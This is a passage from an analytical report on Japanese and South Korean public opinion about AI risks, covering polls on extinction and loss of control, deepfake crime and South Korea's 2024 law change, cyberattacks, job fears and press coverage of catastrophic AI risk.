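| Human control | Eight in ten want AI kept under human control (Fortune) | 71% of 143 South Korean managers think humans can control AI (Kwon) | Not at all: a wish from the public against a prediction from managers |
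| Priority | 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues (Jain) | Just over a third across 15 countries, including Japan, rank AI among top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media) | Badly: pooled countries and a different ranking |
| Harm against benefit | 53% expect more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 19% of South Koreans say the risks outweigh the benefits, 2024 (Maeil Business Newspaper) | Loosely: two years apart, and neither is about extinction |

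In Pew's survey, Americans were far more likely than Japanese or South Koreans to be mainly concerned about AI, so a smaller share of people in the two Asian countries would probably say they feared extinction. Scaling down the American figures for fear of extinction by that gap would not give a reliable estimate, because nobody knows whether fear of extinction rises in step with general concern.

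### Low worry, low priority and unasked questions

The public may seem quiet about catastrophic AI risk because people aren't worried, because they are worried but care more about other things, or because pollsters haven't asked them. Each explanation would have different implications for a politician deciding whether to act.

Low worry is most plausible in South Korea. The ministry's respondents saw more benefits than risks by three to one, and South Korea had the smallest share of people mainly concerned about AI in Pew's survey. But people can view AI favourably and still believe it is dangerous. In Tanibe's Japanese sample, 46.0% thought that AI did more good than bad and 65.8% expected unforeseen risks, so at least 11.8% must have believed both. South Koreans who enjoy using chatbots could likewise expect a future system to escape human control.

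The case for low worry is even weaker for Japan. The 47% from 2020 and the 65.8% from 2024 are both high, though the first comes from one age group and the second from a question that doesn't mention catastrophe. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which covers more than 30 countries, Japan also had some of the lowest rates of agreement with all eight statements about AI, on subjects such as understanding, trust, excitement and nervousness. If this partly reflects a reluctance to agree with any statement, a poll asking Japanese people whether they agree that AI threatens humanity would understate their worry.

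It is well documented that people in the United States can worry about AI without treating it as a political priority. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought that AI would probably cause human extinction, but 25% of all voters thought so without ranking AI among their two most important issues. So about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. They made up about 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with the 6% of all voters who ranked AI that high, so expecting extinction made almost no difference to whether people treated AI as a leading political issue.

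This may be because voters think the danger is far off, or that no party can do anything about it. Some may have called extinction likely without having thought much about it before the interview. Priorities can also change quickly, or seem to when the question changes. In CNN's September poll, 64% of registered voters said that AI and data centres would be very important in the November midterm elections. That question let voters call any number of issues very important, rather than limiting them to their top two. It also covered data centres, whose construction is a local grievance as well as an AI issue.

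Japanese or South Korean opinion might follow the same pattern, but finding out would require asking the same people both questions, as Jain did. Public First's 15-country poll covered both fears and priorities. It averaged about 1,200 respondents per country, enough for a national estimate with a margin of error of about three points. If reported separately, its Japanese results would show whether people who fear that AI will take control also rank this among their top concerns. The poll did not include South Korea, so it can't be used for the same check there.

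The third situation, surveys that didn't ask, is the easiest to show. Pew's 2025 questions covered awareness of AI, excitement and concern, and trust in regulators. Neither the eight statements in Stanford HAI's chart nor Tanibe's six risks include loss of control. These omissions are unsurprising, since the researchers were studying general attitudes or everyday harms.

Reluctance to ask people about a speculative future can't be the reason in every case. In a survey published in August 2026, the news agency Jiji Press asked Japanese people whether more advanced AI would replace their friends and families (*1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family*, 2026). About 24.9% said it would and 65.1% said it would not. Only 30.8% said they used generative AI, but nine in ten gave an opinion on what more advanced AI would do. They could have answered a question about losing control of AI in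 the same way.

The lack of polling may also hold back public demand. A poll on extinction generates news coverage, gives campaigners a figure to cite and shows legislators how many voters might care. American campaigners can cite Quinnipiac's finding that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slow development. Japanese or South Korean campaigners who can't find a similar domestic figure have to cite a foreign one, which a minister can easily dismiss because it doesn't measure opinion at home.

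## Deepfakes, false information and cyberattacks

Pollsters have rarely asked people in Japan or South Korea about extinction, but they have repeatedly asked about fake images, false information and online crime. In some polls, up to nine in ten people say they are worried about these harms. In South Korea, anger over sexual deepfakes led parliament to toughen the criminal law within weeks. This is the clearest case in either country of public demand producing legislation on AI.

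### South Korea: nine in ten call deepfake crime serious

On 4 and 5 November 2025, the polling company Realmeter asked 1,007 South Korean adults how seriously deepfake crimes affected society. Park reports in *Survey shows Deepfake crimes seen as growing threat to young people* that 90.2% considered the effect serious, including 65.2% who called it very serious. The share who considered it serious was 95.3% among people in their fifties.

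A larger government survey produced almost the same result. Between September and November 2025, the Korea Media and Communications Commission, the country's media regulator, surveyed 9,296 pupils from fourth grade through high school and 7,521 adults aged 19 to 69. According to Eastern Mirror, 89.4% of the pupils and 87.6% of the adults considered online abuse that uses generative AI, such as deepfake videos, to be serious. Pupils worried most about how easy the material is to make, and adults about the repeated harm it can do to a victim.

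The pupils and adults differed far more in their experience of abuse than in their worry. In 2025, 42.3% of the pupils had experienced online abuse, against 15.8% of the adults. These figures cover every kind of online abuse, much of it sent by text message. Most adults who called AI-driven abuse serious had therefore not experienced any online abuse that year, so their concern probably came from the news or their children.

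Both surveys named a harm that hardly anyone would defend, so figures near 90% don't show that nine in ten people rank deepfake crime above housing or jobs.

Opinion was much milder in a December 2025 poll that asked about AI images in general and left out the word "crime". Hankook Research (한국리서치), in *AI 생성 이미지·영상 인식조사* (2026), reports that 32% of 1,000 adults viewed such images negatively, 15% viewed them positively and 53% chose neither. While 81% called the technology's spread a natural change of the times, 61% also agreed that AI images weaken trust in the press and public institutions. The company invited 39,031 people by text message and email to get 1,000 replies, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

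Young adults saw the most AI images and were the most critical of them. Among people aged 18 to 29, 89% had seen one in the past year, 47% viewed them negatively, and 76% thought they weakened trust in the press and public institutions. Hankook Research suggests that young people see more abuse of the technology because they see more of its output. In Pew's 2025 survey, by contrast, South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited about it.

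The company also showed respondents four real photographs and four images made with the AI generator Sora, and asked which were which. The average score was four out of eight, the same as random guessing. In the youngest group, 73% thought they could tell the difference, compared with 44% of those aged 70 and over, but the two groups scored about the same. Some respondents (14%) mistook all four real photographs for AI images. Deepfakes can therefore do harm even when nobody believes them, by making people doubt genuine pictures.

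Elections are a second local example. Parliament banned deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before a vote, and the ban first applied to the general election of April 2024. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety detected 388 illegal items of AI-made election material in that campaign and 10,510 in the presidential campaign of 2025, according to the Kyunghyang Shinmun (경향신문), a daily newspaper. Officials may have searched harder the second time, but that probably doesn't explain all of the 27-fold rise. The ministry then prepared a detection model for the local elections of June 2026.

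In the December poll, 77% of South Koreans thought that a duty to label AI-made content, which the AI Basic Act was about to introduce, would reduce the spread of fake images. But only 4% said they knew the act in detail, and 30% had never heard of it. When the company showed respondents a video with a caption stating that generative AI had made it, 39% noticed the caption. Among people under 30, 82% noticed it, compared with 14% of those in their sixties.

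### From the Telegram scandal to the law of September 2024

South Korea had already made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of real people when the scandal broke. Parliament added the offence in 2020, along with other changes to the law, after the country learned about the "Nth Room" case, in which men used chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram to sell sexual images of women and girls they had blackmailed. But prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the images, and people who only watched or kept fake images of adults committed no offence.

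Baek and Park (백미연, 박보람) trace the new scandal to the first half of 2024 in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (2025), a study for the women's and family foundation of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. During that period, police revealed that graduates of Seoul National University had made and shared fake sexual images of dozens of women, including fellow students. The press called the case the "Seoul National University Nth Room".

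In August journalists reported on a Telegram room that traded fake images of students at Inha University, and then on similar rooms for individual schools. The newspaper *Hankyoreh* described a Telegram channel with more than 200,000 members in which a program turned ordinary photographs of women into nude images. Social media users compiled lists of the schools named in the rooms. Pupils checked the lists for their own school, and many removed photographs of themselves from the internet.

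The government reacted within days. On 27 August President Yoon Suk Yeol told the cabinet to root out digital sex crimes, and the police announced a seven-month crackdown. Women's groups and students rallied to demand punishment for everyone involved and action against Telegram. On 21 September thousands of women gathered in central Seoul. The state body that reviews online content held talks with Telegram that month, and Park reports that the company agreed to act immediately on deletion requests from the South Korean authorities.

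On 26 September, about five weeks after the reports on Inha University, the National Assembly changed the law on sexual crimes. Anyone who knowingly possesses, buys, stores or watches sexual deepfakes now faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. The maximum sentence for making them rose from five years to seven, and prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker intended to distribute them. The new rules took effect in October.

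Park cites the Ministry of Education's count of 799 pupils and 31 teachers who became victims of the abuse between January and 27 October 2024. The ministry received 504 reports and passed 417 of them to the police. Sixteen of the cases came from elementary schools.

The public appears to have influenced the law, since the demands came first and the law included something campaigners had asked for, the punishment of people who watch. It is less clear that the rallies were decisive. The president gave his order almost four weeks before the largest one, so press coverage and public alarm had already moved the government. The rallies more likely kept up the pressure while parliament worked on the text.

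The law was also unusually easy to write and pass. The offence already existed, and legislators only had to widen it and raise the sentences. No large party had a reason to oppose the changes, which applied to people who make, share or watch the images and placed no duty on the companies that develop image generators. These advantages matter when judging whether weak public demand explains the weak support for promises on frontier AI.

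Realmeter's poll shows that most people still considered the crime serious more than a year after the law changed. The poll came too late to have influenced parliament's decision to change it.

### Japan: fakes top a list on which every risk scores high

*91 Prozent der Menschen in Japan fürchten Manipulation durch KI‑generierte Falschinformationen* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that 91% of people feared manipulation by AI-made false information in an October 2026 poll by the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, one of Japan's largest newspapers. The South Korean results on deepfake crime are about as high, and both are high because the harms are easy to picture and hardly anyone would welcome them.

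Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications used a more detailed method, asking respondents to rate each of eleven AI risks. The online survey, conducted in January and February 2026, drew 1,236 valid replies from people aged 15 to 69, according to *生成AI利用者この1年で倍増 中国、米国、ドイツとの差依然大* (2026). The ministry published the results in its yearly white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026). The most common worry was mistaking a realistic fake for the real thing, which 74.9% rated as a risk. This was also the most common worry in the United States, Germany and China, so Japan's concern about fakes is not unusual.

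Two other risks, that bad judgements by AI would cost lives or property and that criminals would misuse AI, came close with between 71% and 74%. The lowest score was 65% and none was above 75%, so the results give little indication of which risks people want their government to tackle first.

The list had no item on losing control of AI. If it had included one, the result might well have fallen in the same range, but it would have been weak evidence of public alarm, since about two thirds of respondents also saw a risk in many people using the same AI model and ending up with similar opinions.

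Concern rose from the previous year on every risk that appeared in both surveys. On average, the share of respondents who saw a risk rose by about eight points, while the share who answered "don't know" fell by about nine, from 21% to 12%. The rise therefore probably came more from people forming an opinion for the first time than from people changing their minds. The newer survey also added 15- to 19-year-olds, who use AI more than any other age group.

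Over the same year, the share of respondents who had ever used generative AI rose from 26.7% to 58.8%. If using AI made people trust it, worry about its risks should have fallen.

Many generative AI users in Japan worry about false information and also say the technology has improved their lives. In February 2026, the Consumer Commission, an advisory body under Japan's Cabinet Office, surveyed 1,442 users, with equal numbers of men and women in each of seven age groups from the teens upwards (*生成AI利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果*, 2026). About 60% named the spread of false information as a worry, and about as many named invasion of privacy and the loss of thinking skills (*10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成AI調査*, 2026). Yet 57% said generative AI had made their lives better, and only 1.5% said it had made them worse.

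Not all worry about false information is about AI. In *ICTリテラシー実態調査* (2026), Japan's communications ministry surveyed 5,640 people online in May 2026 about how they judge what they read. Of these, 80.6% thought they might be coming across false information, fake videos or fraudulent advertisements, and 56.4% thought they could be taken in. The ministry also tested respondents on seven false claims that had already circulated, such as the claim that Pfizer had admitted its Covid vaccine caused bowel cancer. Most of these claims could have been written without AI. Respondents who had come across the claims thought them true in 48.4% of cases.

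As in South Korea, confidence was a poor predictor of skill. The people who most strongly denied that a deepfake could fool them did worst on a test of media knowledge. In this group, 61.5% got all five questions wrong, compared with 39.5% of the whole sample.

The survey also asked what people expected of different institutions, and 51.7% wanted the government to pass or revise laws, while 51.3% wanted it to publish accurate information. Respondents could choose multiple answers, so the 51.7% shows that people would accept a law, but not that they are demanding one. It is still more direct evidence of support for legislation than an answer about worry, because the question was about a specific government action.

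Yamaguchi Shinichi, a researcher at the International University of Japan who advised the ministry on the survey, argues that fakes also harm people who are not fooled by them. In an interview for the white paper, he said that people who know fakes are circulating have to keep asking whether what they see is true, and that this worry itself does great harm to society. He also pointed out that a few years ago only people with skill or money could make convincing fake videos.

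### Japan: more data breaches, and support for government action

Cyberattacks became a prominent issue in Japan in the autumn of 2026. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the earlier rate. Investigators think many of the attacks involved AI. On 26 October Prime Minister Takaichi met the responsible ministers to discuss cybersecurity.

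*76 Pct of Japanese Back Greater Govt Role in Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that 76.9% of respondents to a Jiji Press survey wanted the central government to be more involved in companies' efforts to prevent leaks of personal information through cyberattacks. Another 9.5% were opposed, and 13.6% had no clear opinion. Interviewers approached 2,000 people aged 18 and over between 13 and 16 November, and 57.1% gave valid answers.

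Jiji's report attributes the surge in breaches to the rise of AI, but the question it describes doesn't mention AI. The poll therefore can't show whether respondents blamed AI for the attacks, let alone frontier models. Someone who wants the government to help shops protect customer records may believe the attackers didn't use AI, or may not have thought about what tools they used.

The white paper provides some indirect evidence. More than 70% of its respondents, surveyed months before the autumn attacks, saw a risk that criminals would misuse AI. Most Japanese people therefore accept that AI can help criminals, and many probably made the connection when newspapers reported that AI had played a part in the attacks. They may not have blamed frontier models, though, because attackers can also use older models or models that anyone can download, and few people outside the industry could tell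 which kind had been used to break into a company's computers.

The Hiroshima code, which Japan helped write, calls for developers to watch for models that could help with offensive hacking. Cyberattacks are therefore among the few everyday harms that the code also treats as a severe risk. People who blamed frontier models for the autumn breaches would have a reason to want the code enforced. But 76.9% of respondents backed a measure aimed at the companies that hold the data, not at the companies that build AI. Pollsters could learn more by asking the same people whether they think AI caused the attacks and whether the government should test new models before release.

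### Victims, local cases and offences

These harms attract public concern partly because people can often identify the victims. A fake sexual image shows the face of a real pupil or teacher, and other pupils may know who made it. After a data breach, a company can write to the customers whose records it lost. False information is harder to trace to a victim, unless it targets a public figure such as an election candidate.

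These incidents also happen locally. In August 2024, a parent in Incheon or Suwon could find a familiar name on a list of schools. Regional newspapers can report local cases and local officials can act on them, which is one reason a provincial foundation commissioned Baek and Park to study Gyeonggi's response. The Japanese breaches had a similar effect because they affected companies that people used.

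Finally, the law can punish the acts behind all three harms, though some more easily than others. Sexual deepfakes are the easiest, because police can find the maker and parliament can raise the sentence. Hacking is also a crime, but the attackers are often abroad and unidentified, so punishment is unlikely to help much. That may be why Jiji asked about prevention and why so many people supported it. Spreading falsehoods is usually legal, and a general ban would threaten free speech. South Korea's election law avoids much of this problem by covering only AI-made campaign material in a fixed period before a vote.

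Catastrophic AI risk has none of these features yet. No town has suffered an AI catastrophe, so newspapers can report experts' warnings but have no victims to interview. A catastrophe would harm millions of strangers or everyone, and a criminal offence would have to cover building or testing a model rather than the harm itself.

Despite these differences, the public can still support precautions. Most of the Japanese who backed a larger government role in cybersecurity wanted protection against future attacks, and Japan's building codes protect people from earthquakes that have not happened. In both cases, though, people had already seen the damage such events cause. The 90% who call deepfake crime serious are not evidence of support for rules on frontier AI, because they were judging a crime that had already reached their schools.

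## Jobs and the fear of falling behind

Hardly anyone defends deepfake crime, which made it easy for South Korea's parliament to act. Job losses from AI are harder to act on, because people who expect them may still want more AI. A worker who fears unemployment could ask the government to slow AI down, or to speed it up so that the country's companies survive foreign competition. Surveys in both countries show signs of both reactions.

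### South Korea: the most pessimistic about jobs

In the 37-country survey that Lippert reported in September 2026, Pew asked people how AI would affect the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years. According to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), 76% of South Koreans expected fewer jobs, a share matched only in Australia. The share was 71% in the United States, and the median across countries was 46%, with another 25% unsure. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026, and the job question probably comes from the same round. South Koreans were also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor (54%), according to the Russian news site APN.

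A year earlier, South Korea had the smallest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI in daily life of the 25 countries Pew surveyed. The two results are compatible because someone who expects fewer jobs may be close to retirement, or may think that other people will lose their jobs while everyone benefits.

But many South Koreans fear for their own jobs. In June 2025, 67% of 1,000 adults who use the internet agreed that they were afraid AI could someday eliminate their job, according to S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026). The American figure, from a survey of 2,500 people three months earlier, was 45%. Fear in South Korea barely varied with age. About 70% of people aged 25 to 44 agreed, as did 67% of those aged 55 and over. Few agreed strongly, and the agree-or-disagree format may have raised the share who agreed.

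The figure was lower when pollsters asked workers what they expected. Gapjil 119, a civic group that campaigns against workplace abuse, commissioned an October 2025 survey of 1,000 workers. It found that 48.2% thought AI would eventually replace their own job and 77.9% were concerned that it would increase inequality, according to AJP's *78% of S. Korean workers fear AI will worsen inequality* (2026). Workers in their twenties were the most pessimistic: 58.1% expected to be replaced, compared with 43.2% of those in their fifties. Asked when it would happen, 41.1% chose more than five years and 36.3% three to five years.

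An August 2026 survey asked younger people about a shorter period. The Federation of Korean Industries, a big-business group also called the Korea Economic Association in English, commissioned the polling agency Mono Research to survey 1,000 people aged 19 to 34 who were working or looking for work. The Korea Times' *Young people expect AI to replace desired jobs within 5 years* reports that 53.9% thought AI would probably replace or shrink their current or desired job within five years. The share was 63.8% among job seekers and 49.4% among those with jobs. These figures imply that job seekers made up about 31% of the sample, so a sample with a smaller share of them would have given a lower total.

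Views differed by occupation almost as much as by employment. Asia Business Daily's *One in Two Young People Say "AI Will Replace Jobs"* reports that 58.4% of office workers, managers and professionals saw a high risk to their jobs, compared with 45.8% of people in manual work, farming and fishing. Their main worry was being unable to start a career, because 65.6% feared that AI would take over the simple tasks from which new recruits learn.

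Hiring figures make the fear understandable, but they don't show that AI is the cause. At 113 large companies, new hires fell from 109,456 in 2023 to 92,680 in 2025, and the share aged 30 or under also fell. The split between young and old was widest in industries that depend on domestic demand, such as retail, food and construction. Most of these are not the industries where young people most expect AI to replace them, so a weak economy may explain much of the fall.

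These results are hard to reconcile with the 2025 survey for Google, in which most South Koreans reportedly expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated. Opinion is unlikely to have reversed within a few months, so the Google result, which was already doubtful, now looks even less reliable.

Worry about jobs has probably grown in South Korea. *A Comparative Study of Citizen Perceptions of Societal Challenges in Welfare States* (Shin, Woo and colleagues, 2024) compared ten countries using online panels run by the polling company YouGov. Of 2,004 South Koreans, 42.5% were worried about automation, including AI, and 53.5% were worried little or not at all. That was close to the ten-country average. The size of any increase since then is uncertain because the question was broader than later questions and three quarters of the South Korean sample had a university degree.

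### Japan: similar forecasts, less alarm

Japan was less pessimistic than South Korea about AI's effect on jobs in Pew's 2026 survey. More Japanese people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it, as in every other country surveyed except Nigeria. APN's list of the seven most pessimistic countries ends with France at 60% and does not include Japan, so Japan's figure was probably below 60%.

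The best comparison of Japanese and American workers is an online survey of full-time workers in both countries by researchers at the Bank of Japan, the Bank of Korea and the job-search company Indeed. Workers in Japan expected generative AI to replace 10% of jobs within a year, 20% within five years and 30% within ten, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. American workers gave the same forecasts for one and five years but expected 33% within ten.

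| | South Korea | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect fewer jobs in their country over 20 years, 2026 (TechSpot, APN) | 76% | Probably under 60% | 71% |
| Afraid that AI could someday eliminate their own job, 2025 (S&P Global) | 67% | Not surveyed | 45% |
| Share of jobs that workers expect generative AI to replace within 10 years (Indeed Hiring Lab) | Not surveyed | 30% | 33% |

A forecast that AI will replace 30% of jobs does not necessarily mean that people fear unemployment, especially in Japan, where large employers often move staff to other duties instead of dismissing them. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and the labour market in Japan* reports that Japanese workers who use AI are more likely to expect it to create jobs than to destroy them. However, only a minority of people in Japan use AI at work, and they are probably more confident than other workers.

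The Sasakawa Peace Foundation is more pessimistic, citing surveys in which Japanese workers reported high anxiety about losing their jobs to AI. One of the studies it cites, by the economist Morikawa, found more fear among younger workers and those on non-standard contracts. Surveys of full-time workers miss many people on such contracts. Both accounts may therefore be right, with employees in secure jobs fairly calm and those in insecure jobs anxious.

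*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports on a survey of 29 countries, including Japan and South Korea. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes on jobs, driverless cars and surgery by robots. The rest was among people in the same country, which is another reason not to treat each public as if its members held the same views. In the average country, about 60% of adults worried that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. The share ranged from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines, and was 68% in the United States.

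According to APN, the recent rise in concern about AI in daily life came mainly from younger people and was especially visible in Japan and four other countries. Concern is also growing among young Americans, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links this to the fear that AI will take jobs.

### Whether a shortage of workers reduces the fear

Japan's population is ageing and shrinking, and many employers can't fill their vacancies. AI threatens fewer people when it does work that nobody is available to do. The OECD's *Preparing for the impact of AI on job quantity and skills needs* argues that job losses from AI may be less common in Japan than elsewhere because of these shortages and the custom of long-term employment. It adds that many Japanese workers, particularly in highly skilled occupations, expect AI to create more jobs than it destroys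 over the next ten years.

Japanese people often hear AI described as a remedy for the labor shortage. For example, Japan Today's *Japan becomes a testing ground for AI employees* presents autonomous AI "employees" as a way to ease it. The public seems to accept the idea, since most respondents to the 2023 Mainichi poll endorsed it.

But Japan's shortage of workers is little comfort to people such as bank clerks whose work a chatbot can do, because the shortage is not in the jobs that AI threatens most. OECD's *AI use in the Japanese workplace* cites the Bank of Japan's June 2025 business survey, in which companies in construction and accommodation were the most likely to be short of workers. It also reports that workers in accommodation and restaurants were less likely to use AI than those in finance, manufacturing or information technology.

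The *Yomiuri Shimbun* asked 41 leaders of major Japanese companies about generative AI in late 2025. According to The Star's *AI will reduce Japan's workforce in next 10 years, executives say* (2026), 18 expected it to shrink their workforce, five of them by 10% or more. They named data entry, document preparation and call centres as the work most at risk. Another 15 expected no effect on employment.

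Cuts are most likely to fall on graduate recruitment, because a company can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. News On Japan's *AI Reshapes Japan's Job Market* reports that 25 of 111 leading companies surveyed by the news agency Kyodo in spring 2026 planned to hire fewer new graduates in the 2027 financial year. These cuts may also have causes other than AI. Choi (최), 2026, in *"AI 효율화"⋯日기업 22%, 3년 뒤 채용 축소 검토*, told South Korean readers that 22% of Japanese companies in another survey were considering hiring fewer people because of generative AI. Choi also noted that the chronic labour shortage was leading companies to retrain and move existing staff rather than lay them off.

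South Korea is a useful test of the theory that labour shortages reduce fear of AI, because it too has an ageing population and industries that can't find workers. When the business federation asked young South Koreans how best to stabilise youth employment, 15.9% chose better working conditions in industries short of labour. They evidently knew such vacancies existed, yet more than half expected AI to replace or shrink the job they had or wanted. Japan's shortage probably does reduce fear among people in secure jobs and older workers who will retire before a replacement arrives, but much less among students hoping for office work.

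### Robots at Hyundai and an algorithm at IBM Japan

South Korea's best-known labour dispute over humanoid robots began in January 2026, after Hyundai Motor presented a factory version of Atlas, a robot made by its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics. Hyundai planned to use the robots at its plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028. Its South Korean union saw them as a threat to members' jobs and declared that not one would enter their workplaces without an agreement between labour and management.

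President Lee Jae-myung responded publicly that society could not avoid the change and would have to adapt quickly. The union wanted a say over when and how the robots arrived, not a ban, and its members feared that production would move to heavily automated American factories. The company could argue that it was protecting jobs too, because rivals in China and the United States were also building humanoid robots and a carmaker without them would eventually lose jobs of every kind.

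A dispute over AI at IBM Japan concerned pay rather than redundancy. In 2019 the company began using its Watson AI system to help managers decide on pay. A union asked what data the system used and how it reached its recommendations, but IBM declined to give details. The union took the matter to Tokyo's labour relations commission in 2020. In a 2024 settlement, IBM agreed to explain more about what the system considered.

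Both unions asked for influence over how an employer uses AI. Neither dispute concerned what frontier models might be able to do, and settling either one would not address the risks named at Seoul. Still, the Hyundai case is a sign that AI can mobilise organised workers in South Korea long before the robots reach their factories.

### Falling behind, as a worker and as a country

In the youth survey, 64.7% of respondents said AI helped them improve their skills and career prospects, and 53.6% feared falling behind because others used it better. At least 18.3% must have said both. These respondents have a reason to learn AI faster, and little reason to want it slowed unless everyone else slows down too. Most respondents (67.7%) also thought that differences in AI skills would widen the gaps in income and careers among young people.

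An experiment on Japanese workers by the Indeed survey researchers shows the same reaction more clearly. Some participants were told that experts expected generative AI to replace 14% of current jobs, and others were told 47%. Participants then revised their own forecasts. In Japan, each extra percentage point in the share of jobs people expected to disappear within a year raised their intention to use generative AI at work by 4.9 points. Because the forecasts were assigned at random, the effect can't simply be due to keen AI users having more dramatic views of the technology.

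Japanese workers revised their forecasts only slightly. For every point by which the expert figure exceeded a worker's one-year forecast, the worker raised that forecast by about 0.03 points. Someone who had expected 10% and then read 47% would raise their forecast by about one point and become roughly five points more likely to intend to use AI. Americans showed no such increase, and college-educated Americans became more pessimistic about the demand for labour. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that the Japanese had more room to catch up, since 31% of them used generative AI privately, compared with 69% of the Americans.

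Evidence that Japan lags as a country comes mostly from companies and economists. The OECD lists how widely AI is used at work among three areas where Japan appears to be falling behind. In early 2026 the consulting group PwC surveyed about 3,000 managers at large companies in six countries. Only 9% of those in Japan said AI had performed well above their expectations, the lowest share, according to Japan Today's *Japan ranks lowest among 6 nations in survey on expectations of AI use*. South Korea had the second-lowest share at 11%, compared with 38% in the United States.

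A manager disappointed with AI's results may decide that the company must catch up, or that the technology isn't worth the trouble. Neither reaction shows how much ordinary voters worry about national competitiveness. GZERO Media reports that in Public First's 15-country poll, more people named AI development as a top concern than named geopolitical rivalries, but that result is pooled across all the countries.

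South Koreans seem more sensitive to foreign competition, at least indirectly. Shin and colleagues found that they were more concerned about globalisation than the ten-country average, although they were less worried about immigration and slightly less worried about war. This surprised the researchers, because South Korea competes so successfully abroad. Globalisation covers far more than AI, but South Korea's economy depends on exporting chips, cars and ships, so its people have good reason to fear that a rival will overtake it.

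### Speed against safety

The most direct South Korean evidence on this choice is the science ministry's 2024 survey, in which 55% put innovation ahead of regulation. Shin and colleagues found that South Koreans were less supportive than people in the United Kingdom and Finland of independent institutions to monitor and regulate generative AI, and more comfortable than average with driverless cars and AI that diagnoses disease. Both sources support a South Korean preference for innovation, but they predate the latest models and the warnings of 2026.

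Americans answered very differently in September 2026. More of them wanted to pause AI development than to continue it, and most told Quinnipiac that they supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

The wording of the questions explains part of the difference. "Innovation" sounds attractive and was presented without a downside, while "regulation" can suggest paperwork. Quinnipiac mentioned a downside, slower development, but paired it with safety, which few people oppose. The 55% would probably have been lower if the Korean ministry had asked about independent tests to stop dangerous models, and American support for a pause would probably have been lower if respondents had been told it would let China take the lead.

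Job worry alone cannot explain the rest of the difference. Pew found that 76% of South Koreans and 71% of Americans expected fewer jobs, yet South Koreans do not share the American wish to slow AI down. The policies workers want may matter more. In the Gapjil 119 survey, 83.3% of workers wanted a stronger social safety net and 70% supported taxing companies that profit from AI to help the public. The young people surveyed by the business federation most often chose support for companies that hire young workers (23.8%) and more entry-level work experience (23.7%).

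The sponsors had their own interests. A campaign group for workers found support for taxing profits, and an association of large companies found support for subsidising employers. All of these measures would let AI development continue at full speed while the government compensated those who lost from it.

Worry about jobs can lead to regulation when workers blame employers for using AI and ask the state or their union to limit its use. The fear of falling behind makes regulation less likely, because a country that restrains its own companies may lose the same jobs to foreign ones. Workers who believe this will oppose limits on AI to protect their jobs. Rules that apply to every country would weaken this argument, which is one reason international promises like those made in Seoul could appeal to people who oppose national restrictions.

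In South Korea, worry about jobs is more widespread than the fear of falling behind, but the wish to keep up appears stronger when people have to choose. Political incentives also favor keeping up, since the president campaigned on huge investment in AI. Both concerns seem weaker in Japan, where fewer people expect job losses and the strongest evidence about competitiveness is about managers, not the public. The experiment on Japanese workers suggests that the threat of replacement also encourages them to use AI more than to resist it. But the participants weren't choosing a policy, and the Japanese citizens in Ogawa's study accepted stricter rules for riskier AI.

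## How much attention the press gave to catastrophic AI risk

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often Japanese or South Korean newspapers report warnings that AI could kill everyone or escape human control. Researchers have counted articles on AI, sorted them by topic and judged whether they stress opportunity or danger, but they have either left out catastrophic risk or grouped it with privacy and job losses. Studies of other countries' news and a handful of articles from 2026 suggest that catastrophic risk takes up a small share of AI coverage in both countries and usually appears as a foreign story. The warnings come mostly from American companies and researchers, while deepfakes and job cuts give reporters local victims, unions and employers to write about.

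### Counting words in news archives

South Korean researchers can search BIGKinds, a free archive of newspaper and broadcast news run by the Korea Press Foundation, or Naver, the country's largest internet portal. *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk* (Kim and Jung, 2025) cites a survey in which 69% of South Koreans reached the news through search engines and aggregators, compared with an average of 33% across 46 countries. Japan's national newspapers each have their own database, so researchers have to repeat a search in several.

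The simplest way to measure press attention is to count the articles that contain a chosen word, but raw counts mislead when coverage of the whole subject is growing. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that almost any topic related to AI took up more space in the news after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a newspaper ran 10 articles on extinction among 1,000 on AI in one year, and 40 among 8,000 the next, the count would quadruple while the share fell by half, from 1% to 0.5%. Ryazanov and colleagues also found that danger and risk took up a growing share of AI coverage, but that share includes every kind of harm, not only catastrophe.

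The Japanese book chapter *AI・ロボット・サイボーグに対する社会的眼差しの変化と夢* (2021) reports that the number of newspaper articles on AI peaked in 2018 and then gradually fell. Anyone who measures the growth of Japanese coverage from 2020 or 2021 therefore starts from a low point.

The choice of search words causes bigger problems, because neither Japanese nor Korean has a standard term for extinction, loss of control or superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

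| Idea | Korean terms | Japanese terms | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 멸종, 멸망 | 絶滅, 滅亡 | 멸종 and 絶滅 also appear in articles about endangered species, including ones that scientists track with AI |
| Loss of control | 통제 상실, 통제 불능, 제어 불가 | 制御不能, 暴走 | 暴走 ("running wild") also describes cars and motorcycle gangs |
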